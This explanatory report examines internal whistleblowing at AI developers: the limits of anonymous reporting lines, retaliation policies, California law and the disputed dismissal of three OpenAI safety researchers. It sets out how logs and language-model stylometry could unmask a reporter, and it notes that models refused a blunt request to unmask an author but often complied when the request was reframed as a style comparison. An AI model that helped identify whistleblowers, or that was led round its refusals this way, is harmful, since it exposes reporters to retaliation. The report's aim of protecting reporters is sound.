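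Anonymity barely hinders an investigation when staff report a broken rule, because the investigator can check the records without knowing who sent the tip. If a report instead alleges that a test method is unsound, the investigator may need a long technical discussion with its author, which is slow through an anonymous mailbox. The author can't mention that she has spent five years designing such tests, because that might identify her. Yet staff who dispute a judgment may have as much reason to fear their managers as staff who report a broken rule.

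Anonymity also makes it easier to lie. OpenAI does not protect people who knowingly make false reports, but it can't discipline someone it can't identify. A malicious report could put an innocent colleague through interviews and a search of their messages. Investigators could limit the harm by checking the records before interviewing anyone and by asking the reporter for a detail that only a genuine witness would know. Both steps add work, but neither requires the reporter's name.

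The main argument for accepting these drawbacks is that some people would otherwise stay silent. AIWI notes that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. That figure overstates the danger of internal reporting, because employers often can't punish people who went straight to the agency without their knowledge. Still, it suggests that employers retaliate when they know who complained, and an anonymous line is meant to prevent this by hiding the reporter's identity.

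An anonymous reporter can also give her name later, but she can't take it back once she has given it. The engineer might send the settings first, see whether the investigator takes them seriously, and agree to a meeting only once she trusts him.

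## Whether anonymity survives workplace monitoring

OpenAI and Anthropic promise anonymity only within their reporting tools. Employers also run the laptops, networks, document stores and chat systems that employees use, and records from these could reveal who wrote a report without any request to the reporting tool's vendor. Anyone who designs or audits an anonymous channel needs to examine those systems too.

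### What a developer records

A company that takes security seriously usually keeps most of these records about its staff.

| Record | What it could show about someone who reported |
|---|---|
| Network and device activity | Her laptop contacted the reporting line, or she copied a file beforehand |
| Sign-ins | She was at work when the report arrived |
| Document access | She opened the test result that the report describes |
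| Chat | She complained about the result to colleagues, and how she writes |
| Badge data | She was in the building on the day of a particular meeting |

The table describes ordinary practice at security-conscious companies, and applying it to a particular AI developer is partly inference. OpenAI's list of misconduct includes bypassing access controls, moving internal information out of the company and using unauthorised communication channels. It would be hard to enforce these rules without recording who opens and transfers files, although OpenAI's policy doesn't describe how it does so. An Anthropic employee wrote in 2024 that staff discuss some compartmentalised work in private Slack channels. Since July 2026, Anthropic's RSP has let the company limit access to its full Risk Reports to as few as 200 people. Controls like these normally leave a record of who opened what.

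OpenAI also invites staff to report leaks and the use of unapproved channels, and it lets its Security and Security Legal teams lead some misconduct investigations. A colleague could therefore report the engineer for discussing the loosened filter with a friend on an unapproved messaging app. The people who then examined her messages might work alongside those handling her own report.

### The case for monitoring

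Security staff have good reasons to keep these records. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so a log entry may be the only sign of a theft. SB 53 treats weight theft that results in death or bodily injury as a critical safety incident, which a developer must report to the state. It can't do that if it hasn't detected the theft. The hardest thief to catch is an employee with legitimate access, who looks much like a whistleblower in the logs. Both open documents outside their immediate work, copy details and contact an outside server. Requiring security staff to ignore that pattern would help thieves as well as whistleblowers.

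AI agents give developers a newer reason to keep logs. When an agent works through an employee's account, the company has to record what both of them do to tell which of them opened a file. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives before the Hugging Face attack were asking for closer monitoring.

Logs also help people who report concerns. An engineer who reports a change to a filter, for example, can point to the record of the change and the account that made it. Without that record, her report would rest on her word alone. An investigator who can confirm a report from the logs doesn't need to know who sent it. Switching off document logs to protect reporters would make their reports harder to prove, so a designer should keep most of the logging and restrict who may search it and for what purpose.

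### Traces of a visit to the line

If an employee opens the reporting line from her work laptop, encryption hides what she writes but usually not the name of the site. OpenAI's line has its own web address, so one entry in a network log could show that her laptop had connected to it. This is true even if the vendor stores no IP addresses, because the employer's equipment records the connection before it reaches the vendor.

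OpenAI's policy links to its anonymous reporting line twice, once through the public address and once through an internal short link of the kind that works only on a company's own network. The internal link is on the page where OpenAI promises that it can't see a reporter's metadata. Internal short links normally pass through the employer's server, which can record who followed them. OpenAI doesn't state in the policy whether its server does this. The Anthropic employee who described that company's line in 2024 found it by searching a list of internal short links and opening the policy document. Someone who did the same and then filed a report from home would still have left traces of searching for and opening the document.

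A single visit to the reporting page is weak evidence that someone filed a report, since people also open the page out of curiosity or during training, but it can help identify the author when combined with the time a report arrived. If a report arrives at 4:10 on a Tuesday afternoon and only one work laptop connected to the reporting page that afternoon, a caseworker who knows the arrival time and can search the network log has almost certainly found the author.

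The mailbox makes the engineer even easier to identify because she has to come back to it. She may log in each time an investigator posts a question or a monthly update. Ten laptops might contact the reporting line in a given week, but after three or four messages, hers might be the only one that connected after each.

### The people who knew the facts

An engineer who avoids the office network altogether could still reveal her identity through what she reports. In a hypothetical case, a developer with 4,000 staff receives an anonymous report alleging that a manager played down a worrying test result. Only 120 staff had permission to see the result, and the document log shows that 30 of them opened it. The report quotes a remark from a meeting that six of the 30 attended, and two of those six had already objected to how the manager described the result.

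The table gives the size of the anonymity set after each step, in people and in bits. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of equally likely candidates, so each bit lost halves the group.

| What the manager takes into account | People left | Bits left | Chance that a guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The staff list | 4,000 | 12.0 | 0.025% |
| Permission to see the result | 120 | 6.9 | 0.8% |
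| The log of who opened it | 30 | 4.9 | 3.3% |
| Attendance at the meeting | 6 | 2.6 | 17% |
| Earlier objections | 2 | 1.0 | 50% |

The vendor's promise still holds in the last row. The vendor stored no IP address and disclosed nothing, and the employer has no access to the line's metadata. The manager used only the report's contents, the company's own records and his memory of who had objected.

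According to *RAT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for tools that remove identifying details from text, official advice on releasing data outside an organisation often recommends groups of at least five, while a stricter standard allows a risk of identification of no more than 5%. The invented report fails the stricter standard as soon as the manager checks who was at the meeting, and the looser one once he considers who objected. Both standards were written for data that strangers will see. A manager knows the six people personally and may act on a hunch, so a group of six protects a reporter less inside a company than the guidance implies.

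The limit on who could see the result causes the biggest drop in the table, about five bits. Developers limit access for good reasons, but each restriction also leaves fewer people who could have written a report about the restricted material. The Anthropic employee conceded in 2024 that when only one person could have made a report, the company can't do much beyond promising not to retaliate.

The last row overstates what the manager can infer. People who have already objected openly have less to gain from anonymity, and a colleague who sat silently through the meeting may be the one who reported. If the manager thinks each objector is five times as likely to have written the report as each of the other four, he should give each objector a 36% chance and each of the others 7%. That leaves about 2.1 bits of uncertainty, roughly the same as if four or five people were equally likely. In practice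 he may decide that it was one of the two objectors, and at least one of them will be wrongly suspected.

The access log can also mislead a manager who is trying to identify a reporter. If the engineer who made the report saw the result on a colleague's screen, she isn't among the 30 people who opened it, and nobody the manager suspects from the log made the report. An auditor should therefore treat attempts to identify a reporter as a danger to other staff as well as to the reporter.

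The engineer could have stayed in the group of 30 by leaving out the quotation. But the quotation may be her best evidence, and OpenAI warns that it might be unable to investigate a report that is too vague. The mailbox partly solves this problem, because she can first tell the investigator which result to look at, let him discover the meeting himself, and quote the remark only if he doesn't.

### The wording of the report

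The text of a report can also identify its author, and language models have made this much easier to attempt. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut et al., 2026) tested whether models could name the author of a single text without web access, a list of candidates or writing samples. One test used 15,136 unpublished, anonymous reviews that 3,342 researchers wrote for the machine-learning conference ICML 2020. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol for 22%, and an open-weight model for 5%.

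These reviews are technical criticism by machine-learning researchers, so they are fairly similar to a report that a safety test was badly designed. On recent public texts, Fable 5.2 was right 87% of the time when it put its confidence at 25% or higher, so a manager using it could tell which of its answers to take seriously.

The method depends on the model having seen a lot of the person's writing during training. Desai and colleagues ran Fable 5.2 five times on Reddit comments. It named the author correctly all five times for 93% of comments by the users most familiar to it, but for only 0.4% of comments by users completely unfamiliar to it. A well-known safety researcher with years of papers and blog posts is therefore much more exposed than an engineer who has never published anything.

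Length also affects how easily a writer can be identified. Fable 5.2 identified the writer for only 14% of stories shorter than 500 words, against 43% of those longer than 4,000 words, though each group contained only about 30 stories. Many reports would be shorter than 500 words.

If a model has no information about an employer's staff, the employer can give it a list of suspects and samples of their writing. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, tested this approach on news articles. They measured features such as sentence length and punctuation, then asked GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, to compare each article with a profile of each suspect. They scored the system by F1, which penalises both missed and false matches and has a maximum of 1. With 500 earlier articles per suspect, the system scored 0.83 for one suspect, 0.60 for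 three and 0.36 for ten. With ten articles per suspect, it scored 0.67 for one suspect and 0.31 for three.

Other work has had better results with less material. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review of the field, describes a method that picked the correct author from ten candidates about 85% of the time, using one sample from each. The texts were film reviews and blog posts, which probably vary more in subject and tone from one author to the next than colleagues' descriptions of the same test.

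Similar subject matter makes identification harder. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave models the title and abstract of a scientific paper and the names of five researchers, one of whom had written it. The best model chose correctly 42% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They compare this with 11% for twenty graduate researchers, but that figure is a poor baseline because it comes from about 100 judgments and is worse than guessing.

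In the version closest to a workplace, the wrong candidates worked on closely overlapping topics. The model's shortlist averaged 2.78 names and included the true author about 51% of the time, compared with about 56% for a random shortlist of that length. When the wrong candidates came from unrelated fields, the model included the author 84% of the time with a shorter list. The six people at the invented meeting are much more like the researchers with overlapping topics. Still, an employer could give a model their past messages as well as their names.

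Large groups offer less protection to someone who has written a lot. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues used an LLM system to match people's LinkedIn profiles to their accounts on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, after removing names and links. They set the system to guess only when about 90% of its guesses would be right. It correctly matched 68% of people when there were 1,000 accounts to choose from and 55% when there were 89,000. A group the size of a company's whole staff would therefore offer such a person little protection.

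A single report contains far fewer clues. In another test, Lermen and colleagues matched Reddit users across film forums. At the same precision, they identified 3% of users who had mentioned only one film in both places, but 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. They acknowledge that their success rates may be higher than real-world ones, partly because people who link their accounts publicly may take less care to hide. They also argue that the models use the same clues as a skilled investigator, at much lower cost. A manager who would never hire a handwriting or language expert can paste a report into a chatbot in a minute.

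Editing a text gives its author limited protection. In the tests by Zhang and Zhang, having a model paraphrase the article lowered the score for one suspect only from 0.83 to 0.76. Telling the model which features had given the author away lowered it to 0.56, close to guessing. Removing names helps even less. In *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026), AI agents searched the web for the people behind anonymised interview transcripts. After the researchers masked names and other identifying terms, at least one agent still identified the person in 85% of a sample of transcripts.

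Desai and colleagues also found that rewriting with AI only partly protects a writer's anonymity, because the content still contains clues. But when a detector judged a published review to be entirely AI-generated, the models named its author only 1% to 4% of the time. The engineer might therefore hide her style better by giving a chatbot a list of facts and letting it write the report than by asking it to polish her own draft. If she does this from a work account, however, the company may have a copy of the conversation.

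None of these studies used workplace reports. If someone with no public writing submits a short, factual report, the text alone would probably not identify them among 4,000 staff. The text is mainly a risk once the logs have reduced the number of possible authors. Suppose that comparing a report with old chat messages makes one person ten times as likely to be the author as anyone else. That person's chance of being the author is 0.25% among 4,000 people, but 67% among the six at the meeting.

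### Safeguards and their limits

**Private devices.** Reporting from a personal phone or computer, away from the office network, is the easiest protection because it keeps the visit out of the employer's network records. The company's policy would need to tell staff this and warn them about personal phones that carry its management software. Document logs would still show that the engineer opened the result at work. She also can't safely take the evidence home. OpenAI counts moving its documents outside its own systems as theft "unless protected by law", and few employees could judge whether that exception covers a photograph of a settings page. It is usually safer to describe where the investigator can find the record. Employers may also ask for access to private devices, as OpenAI did when it asked the three researchers it suspected in September 2026 to unlock their personal phones.

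A company could exclude its anonymous reporting line's address from its network and device logs. Security staff would reasonably object that this creates an unmonitored way to send files out of the company. If the platform lets reporters reopen their attachments, a thief could upload secret documents at work and retrieve them at home. Blocking attachments from work computers while still allowing text would remove most of that risk. Keeping visits unlogged is harder, because several systems may record the same visit, and an administrator may turn logging back on in one of them without considering the reporting line. An auditor can test the exclusion by opening the line from an ordinary work laptop and asking the security team to find the visit.

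The company could also hide visits to the reporting line among automatic ones. If the intranet's home page loaded a small element from the line's web address, every employee's laptop would connect to it every day. Someone reading the logs would then have to pick out real visits by their length or the amount of data sent, which is much harder but may still be possible.

Compliance and security should be separate, so that no one can both read reports and search the logs. OpenAI's arrangement could give the same people both kinds of access when Security leads an investigation. A stricter rule would bar Security from leading any investigation that began with an anonymous report, unless its specialist skills were essential, as with a break-in.

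Investigators will still need records, but their requests can help identify the person who made the report. In the case of the loosened filter, they should ask who changed the settings, not who looked at the change. They could also request every settings change from that month, so that security staff can't tell which one the report was about. Interviewing only the six people from the meeting would reveal to their manager that the information came from there, so investigators should interview everyone who worked on the test.

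The separation is weaker if both teams answer to the same executive, or if the same few people do both jobs, as may happen in a small company. A genuine leak investigation may also involve the documents that a reporter described, and the investigators could find her visit to the reporting line by accident. They should have to leave it out of their findings and tell an independent person, such as outside counsel, that they came across it.

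OpenAI could restore the ban on trying to identify reporters that it dropped from the main text of its policy in 2026, and extend it explicitly to comparing a report with people's writing. AI companies' safeguards are not a substitute for this ban, since Zhang and Zhang found that models usually rejected a blunt request to unmask an author but often complied when asked to compare an article's style with that of known authors.

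Monitoring can help enforce a ban on trying to identify reporters. Most systems that store logs can also record who searches them, so an outside reviewer could check whether anyone searched for the reporting line's address in the weeks after a report. This check can't catch a manager who remembers who objected at a meeting. But under the ban he couldn't openly ask anyone to confirm his suspicion, and a search of the logs would be evidence against him.

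AIWI criticised OpenAI for putting its rule on consent to sharing identifying details only in its European appendix. Applying the rule everywhere would help, but it restricts what the recipients of a report pass on and doesn't stop anyone else from searching workplace monitoring logs.

An independent law firm or ombudsperson could receive the report, rewrite it and pass it on, so that nobody at the company would see the original wording or know exactly when the report arrived. The intermediary should also ask the reporter how many people know each fact, and remove those known to only a few unless the report depends on them. But an intermediary without technical knowledge may remove the wrong details or make the report too vague to investigate. The company would also have to authorise the arrangement in its policy. OpenAI, for example, treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct.

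AIWI runs a more limited service called Third Opinion, which lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. The engineer could use it to check whether her worry is sound before she files a report, which might spare her from asking colleagues who would later remember the question. The service doesn't deliver a report to her employer.

The vendor could hold each report for a random number of days, or release all reports once a week, so that the arrival time no longer matches a visit to the reporting site. Weekly release helps only if the company receives enough reports. If it receives 26 a year, arriving at random, a given report would share its weekly batch with another only about 39% of the time. Batching also leaves the text unchanged, so two reports released together are still easy to tell apart if one is about harassment and the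 other is about a biological weapons filter.

Delaying a report also creates a safety risk, because the loosened filter is already in a released product and another week could matter. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to notify the state of a critical safety incident, and a delayed report could leave the company less time to find out whether one had occurred. The form could let the reporter choose immediate or delayed delivery, and warn her plainly that immediate delivery makes her easier to identify if she is using a work device.

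## Protection from retaliation and whether the promise binds

If a report's contents or the company's logs reveal who wrote it, the writer's main protection inside the company is its promise not to punish her. OpenAI and Anthropic both make that promise in writing. The promise offers little protection if the company defines punishment narrowly or if she can't enforce it after losing her job.

### What the two companies promise

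OpenAI's policy treats an adverse action as retaliation if it is taken because someone used their rights under the policy, or if it is meant to discourage people from raising concerns in good faith. Examples include dismissal, demotion, reduced responsibilities, harassment and a pattern of deliberately isolating someone. The promise of protection also covers people who help a colleague raise a concern, take part in an investigation or refuse to join in misconduct.

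The wording about discouragement matters to people whom a manager wrongly suspects of reporting. In the hypothetical six-person meeting, the manager might drop one of the two objectors from a project when someone else had written the report. The objector had not used any right under the policy, so he would have a complaint if the manager meant to discourage others from reporting, but perhaps not if the manager only wanted revenge. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code also protects employees whose employer merely believes they reported, if the suspected report concerned a violation of law.

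OpenAI's definition of good faith is easier to satisfy than SB 53's test for protection, because an employee need only reasonably believe that a safety concern deserves more attention, not that a catastrophic danger exists. An engineer who can't tell whether a flaw would injure 20 people or 60 can meet OpenAI's definition. She loses protection if she knows her report is false. OpenAI doesn't address whether an employee is protected if she sincerely but unreasonably believes in a danger. It should, because a manager who wanted to punish her could call her belief unreasonable.

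Contractors have the same promise of protection, but their position is weaker. OpenAI asks people who work for it through another company to report concerns to that company first, unless the concern involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. If a staffing agency then stops offering the contractor work, OpenAI can't discipline the agency's manager.

Retaliation is misconduct under OpenAI's policy, so an employee can report it to anyone who receives misconduct reports, or through the Integrity Line. OpenAI may discipline the person responsible, up to dismissal. It does not promise to undo the harm by restoring the employee's old role, correcting a bad performance rating or rehiring her.

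Anthropic's RSP forbids retaliation against people who report noncompliance, so punishing a reporter breaches the RSP. Anthropic has promised to investigate and correct breaches. Correcting this breach should mean reversing the punishment, which is more than OpenAI offers, though Anthropic might interpret its duty more narrowly.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic, published policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that earn protection | Misconduct and AI Safety Concerns | Noncompliance with the RSP |
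| People it covers | Everyone who provides services to the company | Employees and board members, and apparently research partners and evaluation organisations |
| Where to report retaliation | Any misconduct channel | The RSP channel, since retaliation breaches the RSP |
| What the company promises to do | Discipline for the person responsible | Correction of a confirmed breach |

The entry on who can use Anthropic's channel is based on AIWI's reading of the December 2025 text. The first row matters more because an Anthropic employee who argues that a threshold is too lax has only whatever protection the company's unpublished policies provide.

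### Honest feedback and performance management

OpenAI ends its definition of retaliation with an exclusion: "Retaliation does not include honest feedback or performance management." Without some exclusion of this kind, an employee who expected a poor review could file a report the week before and then call the review retaliation, and managers would stop giving useful criticism to employees who file reports.

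But a careful manager who wanted to retaliate would also use performance management. Few managers will write that they are demoting someone for reporting them. They are more likely to lower her rating, put her on an improvement plan or give the interesting work to someone else, which all leave a record that looks like ordinary management. OpenAI lists a cut in responsibilities as an example of retaliation, but a manager can describe the same cut as performance management.

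The most natural reading is that performance management counts as retaliation only when it is a sham. On that reading, the manager's motive decides the question, and his honesty is a poor test of his motive. Suppose the engineer who reported the loosened filter embarrassed her manager. He may then sincerely think that she shows bad judgment and works badly with others. His feedback would be honest, but he would not have given it if she had kept quiet.

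A better exclusion would cover only feedback and performance management that the employee would have received without the report. Under SB 53, an employer must prove something similar in court, but OpenAI's policy has no rule on who must prove what. The company could also have someone outside the manager's chain of command review any sharp drop in an employee's rating in the year after she reports a concern, comparing the new rating with her earlier ones and with those of colleagues who did similar work. The company's current check-in, 30 to 45 days after some investigations close, would often come before her next performance review.

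Such a review is hard to do for an anonymous reporter, because the reviewer doesn't know whose ratings to watch. The reporter could ask for the review through the Integrity Line, but she would have to give up her anonymity to get it.

### Whether an employee could enforce the promise

Most private-sector employees in the United States work at will. In California, the Labor Code presumes that either side can end a job with no fixed term at any time. The employer needs no good reason and generally doesn't have to state one. It still may not dismiss someone for a reason the law prohibits, and it can agree by contract to limit its right to dismiss.

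A company policy can become part of an employment contract. In *Foley v. Interactive Data Corp.* (1988), the Supreme Court of California accepted that an employer's personnel policies and conduct can create an implied promise limiting its right to dismiss employees. The same court made such claims harder to win in *Guz v. Bechtel National* (2000), noting that an employee who has signed an express at-will agreement generally can't rely on an implied understanding to the contrary. Many employers ask new staff to sign one for this reason.

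The employee's best argument is that a promise not to retaliate doesn't conflict with at-will employment, because the company can still dismiss her for any other reason. OpenAI's wording helps her. Its definition of retaliation refers to "your rights under this policy", and its website describes the policy as protecting employees' rights to raise issues. A company that meant only to state an aspiration would have done better to avoid the word "rights". Still, a court could treat the policy as guidance for managers, and she would have to pay for a lawsuit to find out.

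The company can also change its promise. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the Supreme Court of California let an employer withdraw a job-security policy after it had been in force for a reasonable time, as long as the employer gave reasonable notice and did not interfere with vested benefits. An employee who reported while a promise was in force would have a stronger claim than one who reported after the company withdrew it. Anyone about to use a published policy would be sensible to save a dated copy.

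California also allows claims for wrongful termination in violation of public policy, but the public policy has to come from a source such as a constitution or a statute. A company's own safety rules would not be enough.

A company's promise not to retaliate is hardest to enforce in the cases where staff need it most. If an engineer reports a violation of law, a statute probably protects her and the company's policy adds little. The policy may be her only protection if she reports a lawful release that she thinks is dangerous, and the danger falls below SB 53's threshold. A company could bind itself by putting the promise in each employment contract, with a remedy such as reinstatement or a fixed payment. If it never retaliated, this would cost it almost nothing beyond defending some weak claims.

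Anthropic goes beyond a promise and describes internal reports of RSP noncompliance as legally protected, but it is unclear which law it means. A report that the company broke the RSP alleges a violation of SB 53 only if the same conduct also breached the separate Frontier Compliance Framework or another part of the Act, such as its ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Section 1102.5 often wouldn't protect the report either, because missing a deadline in a voluntary policy usually doesn't violate the law.

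Some RSP reports would clearly qualify for legal protection. An employee who showed that Anthropic had weakened its safeguards against biological weapons while publicly claiming otherwise could probably invoke both statutes. But Anthropic can't create a statutory right by announcing that one exists, and an employee who reads the description as legal advice may take a risk she doesn't understand. If she relied on it and lost her job, the description would at least support an argument that the company had made her a promise it should keep. Anthropic could remove the doubt by naming the statutes and separately promising the same protection for reports they don't cover.

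### Digital Realty and reports that stay inside

Under federal securities law, an employee can lose protection by reporting only to her employer, as the employer would prefer. Paul Somers, a vice president at the data-centre company Digital Realty Trust, told senior management about suspected securities violations. He had not gone to the SEC when the company dismissed him soon afterwards. He sued under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which lets a whistleblower go straight to federal court and recover double back pay.

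In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Somers. It held that Dodd-Frank's protection from retaliation covers only people who meet the statute's definition of a whistleblower, which requires giving information to the SEC. An older statute, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, does protect internal reports, but it mainly covers companies with publicly traded securities, and an employee has only 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, a deadline Somers had missed.

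The ruling concerns securities violations, so it would not apply to most reports about AI safety. It would apply if an engineer believed that her company was misleading investors about its safeguards. If she told only Compliance, as OpenAI strongly encourages, she would have no Dodd-Frank protection, and at a privately held developer she generally couldn't use Sarbanes-Oxley either. If she also wrote to the SEC before anyone retaliated, she would have Dodd-Frank's stronger remedy. OpenAI's policy lets her do this without telling the company, but doesn't explain why the timing might matter.

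SB 53 avoids this problem because it also protects covered employees' internal reports, as the pending federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would.

### What the retaliation figures measure

People who advise whistleblowers often warn that more than 90% of retaliation cases involve someone who first reported internally. AIWI's figure of 95% refers to cases the SEC documented. The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, reported in 2010 that about 90% of employees who filed suits under the False Claims Act, a federal law against defrauding the government, had first raised the matter inside the company. The 2010 figure describes people who sued, so it isn't a retaliation rate, though it is easily mistaken for one.

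AIWI's figure is more relevant but second-hand, and anyone who quotes it should check how many cases it is based on, since 19 out of 20 and 950 out of 1,000 are both 95%. The SEC also sees an unusual sample, because it learns about retaliation largely from people who contact it. Many of them will have tried their employer first and gone to the agency because the employer ignored or punished them. Employees whose managers thanked them and fixed the problem have no reason to contact the SEC.

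The risk of reporting internally depends on how many people do so without retaliation, as well as how many suffer it, so even a perfect count of retaliation cases is not enough to calculate it. Suppose 10,000 employees report concerns, 100 of them suffer retaliation, and 95 of those 100 had gone to their employer first. The table shows the risk of retaliation on each route, depending on what share of the 10,000 reported internally.

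| Share of the 10,000 who went to the employer first | Retaliation after internal reports | Retaliation after outside reports |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95 of 8,000, or 1.2% | 5 of 2,000, or 0.25% |
| 95% | 95 of 9,500, or 1% | 5 of 500, or 1% |
| 99% | 95 of 9,900, or 1% | 5 of 100, or 5% |

The 95% figure is the same in every row, but internal reporting is almost five times as risky as outside reporting in the top row, equally risky in the middle one, and about a fifth as risky in the last. Most employees probably report inside their company first, so one would expect a high share of the victims to be internal reporters even if both routes were equally safe.

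Employers also can't retaliate for a report they neither know about nor suspect, and they do know who made a named internal report. This would raise the share of retaliation victims who reported internally, even if employers disliked outside reports far more. The figures are therefore a reasonable argument for anonymity but a poor one for avoiding internal channels altogether.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

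Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang worked on OpenAI's safety and alignment teams. Much of their work concerned the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Researchers can read it to see what a model is planning, and the three worried that new designs would make more of this reasoning invisible. The Wall Street Journal published the fullest account of their dismissal, and Hindustan Times republished it.

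In the summer of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose members included the company's chief scientist, and by August Balesni and colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it.

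Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks. OpenAI had allowed METR to examine the Hugging Face attack, and METR contracted Greenblatt to help read the logs. Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. People inside OpenAI disagreed about how much METR should see. OpenAI says that a vice president, Mia Glaese, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property from outside groups, while Korbak says he warned that METR would get too little access.

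On 1 September, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the company suspected Greenblatt of the leak, and the investigators wanted to read the researchers' Signal chats with him. They found that some of the researchers had set messages in those chats to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October.

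California generally bars employers from asking to see an employee's personal messages unless they reasonably believe the messages are relevant to a misconduct investigation. The employer may then use them only for that investigation or a related proceeding. A leak inquiry could fit this exception. But an employee who unlocks a phone for an investigator has little control over what else the investigator sees, which might include messages to a regulator or a lawyer.

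The three gave different accounts of what OpenAI told them. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He added that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said he was accused of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to mean leaking. Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work, had asked OpenAI to remove it nearly a year earlier, and had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once.

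On 8 October the fired researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety bodies. They denied being The Information's source. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes them as saying they had dealt with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite". They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, to preserve the ability to monitor its models, and to keep discussion open between its researchers and the wider safety field. They also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

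OpenAI replied the next day in a note from its research leaders, which Financial Express printed in full in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and agreed with the letter about monitoring. According to KJZZ, OpenAI also told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

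| Matter | What both sides accept | What they dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with outsiders | OpenAI worked with METR and made Korbak a contact; Korbak used Signal with Greenblatt | Whether the contacts went beyond what OpenAI had authorised |
| Confidential information | OpenAI investigated a suspected leak | Whether any of the three mishandled or shared any |
| The executive's email | Wang had access, which OpenAI says was not in itself the problem | Whether she did anything that justified dismissal |
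| Safety advocacy | All three raised concerns, and OpenAI says it championed their voices | Whether this was why they lost their jobs |

The public evidence does not settle the motive. In OpenAI's favour, the three had argued openly for some time and kept their jobs. thezvi quoted a post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad that he could say so. OpenAI also chose him to work with METR, which seems unlikely if it wanted to silence him. Employers also have legal and ethical reasons not to publish the details of a dismissal.

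On the other side, OpenAI dismissed three prominent internal critics at the same hour and has never publicly described even the kind of information they allegedly mishandled, though it could do so without revealing secrets. Its explanation of Wang's case is especially hard to follow, since a spokeswoman said that access to the mailbox was not the issue. When the company dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 over an alleged leak that he disputed, he says it told him exactly which action it had fired him for.

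OpenAI's rule on Signal could be a genuine reason for the dismissals or a pretext. The spokeswoman said that OpenAI hadn't approved Signal's use but that this wasn't the only reason. Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. If many OpenAI employees use Signal with outsiders and only these three lost their jobs over it, that would be evidence of a pretext. If OpenAI has dismissed or disciplined others for the same thing, its account would be more credible. OpenAI must have at least some of the relevant records, and it could let an independent reviewer examine them without publishing anyone's messages.

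### What the policy would have protected

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy covers the arguments the three researchers made inside the company. A worry that a new design will make models harder to monitor is an AI Safety Concern, and OpenAI encourages staff to raise such concerns in ordinary discussion. The researchers didn't need to file a formal report to be covered. If OpenAI dismissed them for making those arguments, it broke its own policy, even if its executives thought the design was sensible.

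It is less clear whether the policy covers Korbak's work with METR. OpenAI protects people who take part in an investigation, and METR was investigating the Hugging Face attack with the company's permission. But the policy describes investigations of reported misconduct, and OpenAI could argue that it protects only people who take part in those. Adding a sentence that extends the protection to any safety inquiry the company has authorised would settle this.

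OpenAI's policy does not protect disclosures to METR or Redwood Research as reports to an outside authority, because its definition of an authority covers only public bodies, such as regulators, law enforcement agencies and legislatures. A non-profit evaluator is a third party, and OpenAI lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties" as misconduct, along with the use of non-approved communication channels. An employee could therefore commit misconduct by sending an evaluator information over Signal, even if the company wants the evaluator to have that information.

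Companies have good reasons to restrict private channels. OpenAI lists non-approved channels beside a duty to keep records it must legally preserve, and disappearing messages can destroy such records. California's Attorney General opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September, so OpenAI had reason to preserve records about it. However, OpenAI has not publicly given record-keeping as a reason for the dismissals, and that reason would apply to everyone who discussed the attack on Signal.

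The policy would offer the three dismissed employees little help with a retaliation complaint. It covers people who work for OpenAI or provide services to it, and only the European appendix adds former employees. A current employee's complaint might go to Security, whose team carried out the leak investigation. OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest before it assigns a case, which should rule out Security here, but senior leaders decided on the dismissals, and everyone who could investigate works for them.

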